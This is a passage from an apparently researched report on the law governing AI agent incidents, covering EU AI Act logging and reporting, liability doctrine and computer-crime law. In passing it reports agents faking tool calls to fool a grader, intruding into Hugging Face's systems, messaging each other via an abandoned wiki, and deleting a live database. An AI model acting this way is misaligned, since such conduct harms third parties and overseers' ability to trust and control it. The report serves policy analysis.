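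Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI and sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. METR's president testified at the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, and METR published the testimony as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

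The day before the hearing, the Brennan Center, a policy institute, published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which urged the government to examine systemic failures to inform regulation. Blumenthal's questions came closer to such an examination than METR's agreed scope did. He asked when OpenAI learned that its agents were using outside websites, when the company's safety committee heard about the breaches, and whether the board had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

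OpenAI can answer such a letter in its own words. To check the answers, an investigator would need the alerts, internal messages and approval records from May to July. Senate committees can subpoena such records but have no permanent staff of accident investigators to analyse them. Arnold and Llerena wrote in September that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident and OpenAI's conduct. Their proposed agency would open an investigation only after a clear trigger, confine it to the incident that triggered it and protect certain confidential information by law.

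## What the law requires and who is liable

Europe and some American states require certain companies to keep records, supervise their AI systems or report serious incidents, but Congress has not created the investigating agency that Arnold and Llerena proposed. Who pays when an agent causes harm depends on older rules on contracts, negligence and defective products. Those rules are easier to apply when good records exist, but few companies are legally required to keep them yet.

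### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Others are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or policing (Annex III).

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider (usually the developer) to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers and requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

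These articles leave the contents of a log largely open. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists detailed minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that the law prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. If an attacker left a false note in a hiring agent's memory in March and the agent began rejecting good applicants in October, the company might never have logged the note. Even if it had, it could lawfully have deleted that log in September.

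The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to approve each action, and a stop button would have done little to help PocketOS, whose agent deleted the live database in nine seconds. The article also sets no standard for how many mistakes supervisors must catch, so properly trained reviewers could still approve almost everything.

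None of these four articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The bicycle shop's database agent and PocketOS's coding agent would probably never count as high-risk, because the listed purposes don't include cleaning up a customer list or writing software.

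### Who must report an incident, and how fast

Four sets of rules require AI companies to report incidents, and they differ in whom they cover and how quickly they want the report.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026 |
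| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | In force; the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
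| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 has little effect so far, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. It covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law. "Beyond Predictable Paths" notes that harm triggers the duty to report. A company whose agent an attacker has taken over therefore need not report the takeover under this article if no such harm has followed.

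The provider must also investigate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects evidence from changes made as part of an investigation, but it is less clear whether it would stop responders from rebuilding a machine to shut out an intruder, as OpenAI and Hugging Face both did. The Commission had not published its final guidance on the article by July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

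The code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Companies that sign the code must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The final report must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which is the part most likely to identify the human decisions behind the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

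SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company that merely uses an agent has no duty under it. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
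- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the last of these could plausibly apply. OpenAI's agents did fake tool calls to fool a grader, and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. But the developer is the first to judge whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's law, as amended in March 2026, largely follows California's definitions, so its shorter reporting deadline will not reveal many more incidents.

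### The AI Office's first inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request access to them. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people.

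In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the rules. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

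On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the EU could open formal investigations into the two companies that month. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the decision may slip into January, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

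Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The companies have at least one serious argument that it does not. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The argument is much weaker for any model that was already on sale.

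OpenAI has also filed an incident report about the abandoned German website where its agents left each other messages. A Commission spokesperson would not say when OpenAI filed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the events took place in the spring and the law requires a report without undue delay.

The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. Inspectors can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and ask staff for explanations, and the AI Office can order the company to preserve documents. The outside investigators at OpenAI had none of these powers. But the inspectors cannot enter an office in San Francisco, where the staff who approved a test may work.

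### How an agent's act becomes its principal's

An AI agent cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, so it cannot own money or be sued. In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts for a principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Courts can still apply agency law by analogy. A principal has to honour deals it authorised and deals it led an outsider to reasonably believe it had authorised. Suppose the bicycle shop gives an AI agent an account with a wheel supplier, and the agent orders 500 wheels when the manager wanted 50. The supplier can probably hold the shop to the order, because the shop gave the agent the account. The shop would have a better chance of cancelling if the supplier had realised the order was a mistake.

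American contract law has rules for "electronic agents", which it defines broadly enough to include simple ordering software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, two such programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. To enforce the contract, a party must still show that the act is attributable to the other side, for instance through a login. If all of a shop's programs share one login, it may be enough for a supplier to enforce an order, but it won't show the shop's own investigator which program placed it.

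The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. When he sued, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

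The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, so it is a weak precedent for an agent that moves money or deletes data. Moffatt's screenshot of the chatbot's answer does show the value of keeping a record. A California statute now bars a version of Air Canada's argument. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

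### When granting authority is negligent

The two people waiting for refunds were the shop's customers, so they could claim the money under their contracts of sale without proving that anyone was careless. People without a contract usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused their loss. An employer is automatically liable for much of what its employees do wrong at work, but courts have not settled whether the same rule should apply to AI agents. A claimant is therefore safer basing the claim on a careless human decision, such as reusing an account with full access or leaving the approval step off.

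American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

**B < P·L**

This is close to the test for whether an approval step is worth its cost. Leaving out a review that would prevent more loss than it costs would look negligent when the loss falls on other people, though the omission would be easier to defend if the reviewer would catch too few mistakes to justify the cost. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, so they would be more likely to ask whether similar companies limit their agents' permissions and whether earlier warnings had made the danger obvious.

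A negligence claim can also fail if the loss is purely financial, because courts are often reluctant to allow such claims between parties with no contract. The car rental firms that lost their bookings when PocketOS's database disappeared were customers of PocketOS, not of Cursor or Railway, so PocketOS would probably have been the easiest company for them to sue.

### What happens when the transcript is missing

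A claimant normally has to prove the case, but the company usually holds the evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes this for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, when member states must start applying it. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they did not use for work. The bicycle shop could not use the directive to recover the cost of its customer records.

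If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

Suppose a company starts selling a household AI agent in January 2027. It licenses the model from a developer but sells the agent under its own name and runs it on its own servers, so it is both manufacturer and deployer. To save money, it keeps no transcripts. Marta, a customer, asks the agent to free up space in her online storage, and it deletes eleven years of family photographs. Recovering them costs her €2,400. She shows the court her request, the empty folder and the bill, and the court orders the company to disclose the transcript.

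If the company had a transcript and withheld it, the court would have to presume a defect. The result is less certain if no transcript existed, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal. National courts will have to decide whether a company can avoid the presumption by recording nothing. Allowing this would be a bad result, because the least careful companies would benefit most.

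The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage. The directive's recitals mention products that lack legally required logging functions, but the AI Act's logging rule covers only high-risk systems, and a household agent is unlikely to count as one. The court can also presume a defect if Marta shows that one was likely and that the system's complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove.

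Once the court presumes a defect, the company needs the transcript more than Marta does, because it might have shown that she told the agent to delete that folder or approved a list naming the photographs. Without the transcript, the company can offer only general tests of the agent, which are weak evidence of what it did in one particular run.

Marta generally has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The company's liability normally lasts ten years from the sale. A company that keeps logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, may therefore delete evidence it needs for its defence long before anyone sues.

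The directive mainly covers manufacturers and importers. It does not cover a company that only uses someone else's agent, unless that company substantially modifies the product. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims depend on national law.

American federal courts are less generous to claimants when electronic records are missing. A company's duty to preserve them generally begins only when it can anticipate a lawsuit. A judge can tell jurors to assume that lost records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company destroyed them to keep them from the other side. A company that never kept transcripts would usually avoid that penalty.

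### Whether an agent's intrusion is a computer crime

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argued that the announcement seemed to describe every element of a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* is more cautious, concluding that the law would probably prohibit these acts if a human had carried them out, but that no individual directed them.

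The CFAA is difficult to apply because it punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. *AI Gone Rogue*, by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) of the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests a way around this using a provision that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". The paper argues that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world could count as reckless.

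That argument is incomplete because recklessness in this provision applies only to the damage. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional, and a careless test is not an intentional intrusion. The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite do not resolve this problem, because both involved intentional access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread further than he expected, but he had designed it to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker deliberately sent an update to customers' cars and accidentally caused damage.

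What OpenAI's staff knew could strengthen a prosecution. Just Security explains that prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through wilful blindness, where a defendant deliberately avoids learning the facts. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the package server as a route into the network. Letting the run continue may have been reckless, but it is weak evidence that anyone meant the agents to attack Hugging Face or deliberately avoided learning about the attack. Knowledge was also scattered within OpenAI, since those in charge of incident response in early July did not know about the message board. Some American courts let prosecutors combine what different employees knew, but this is controversial, and proving intent by combining what different employees thought is even harder.

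A court must also decide who "accessed" the computer. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon for its users, a federal appeals court ruled on 4 August that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant worked through the user's machine, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court lifted an order that had barred the assistant from Amazon, but the ruling was preliminary. The court left open claims based on contract or negligence, and the possibility that the developer of a more autonomous agent could be liable.

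OpenAI's case differs from Perplexity's on the facts that mattered to the court, because no customer had asked for anything and OpenAI itself was running the agents. It would therefore be easier to argue that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers than that Perplexity accessed Amazon's, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they too must prove a violation. Negligence is probably the better claim because it doesn't require intent, and the developer is the most obvious defendant, according to experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The website Bot Mutiny refers in passing to a "Hugging Face lawsuit" in its list of events involving OpenAI's agents, but this single reference is weak evidence of what anyone has claimed in court.

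Britain has a similar problem with its Computer Misuse Act of 1990. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online. Such an offence would apply to the human decision to release the system, so the law would not have to treat anyone as having intended the agent's act. It would need a careful definition of recklessness, because developers have good reasons to test dangerous abilities before releasing a model.

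In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order can affect which cases prosecutors bring, but not what they have to prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record, before a test begins, each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They present this record as a defence against a charge of recklessness. It could also help a prosecutor if it showed that the person who approved the test had ignored a warning.
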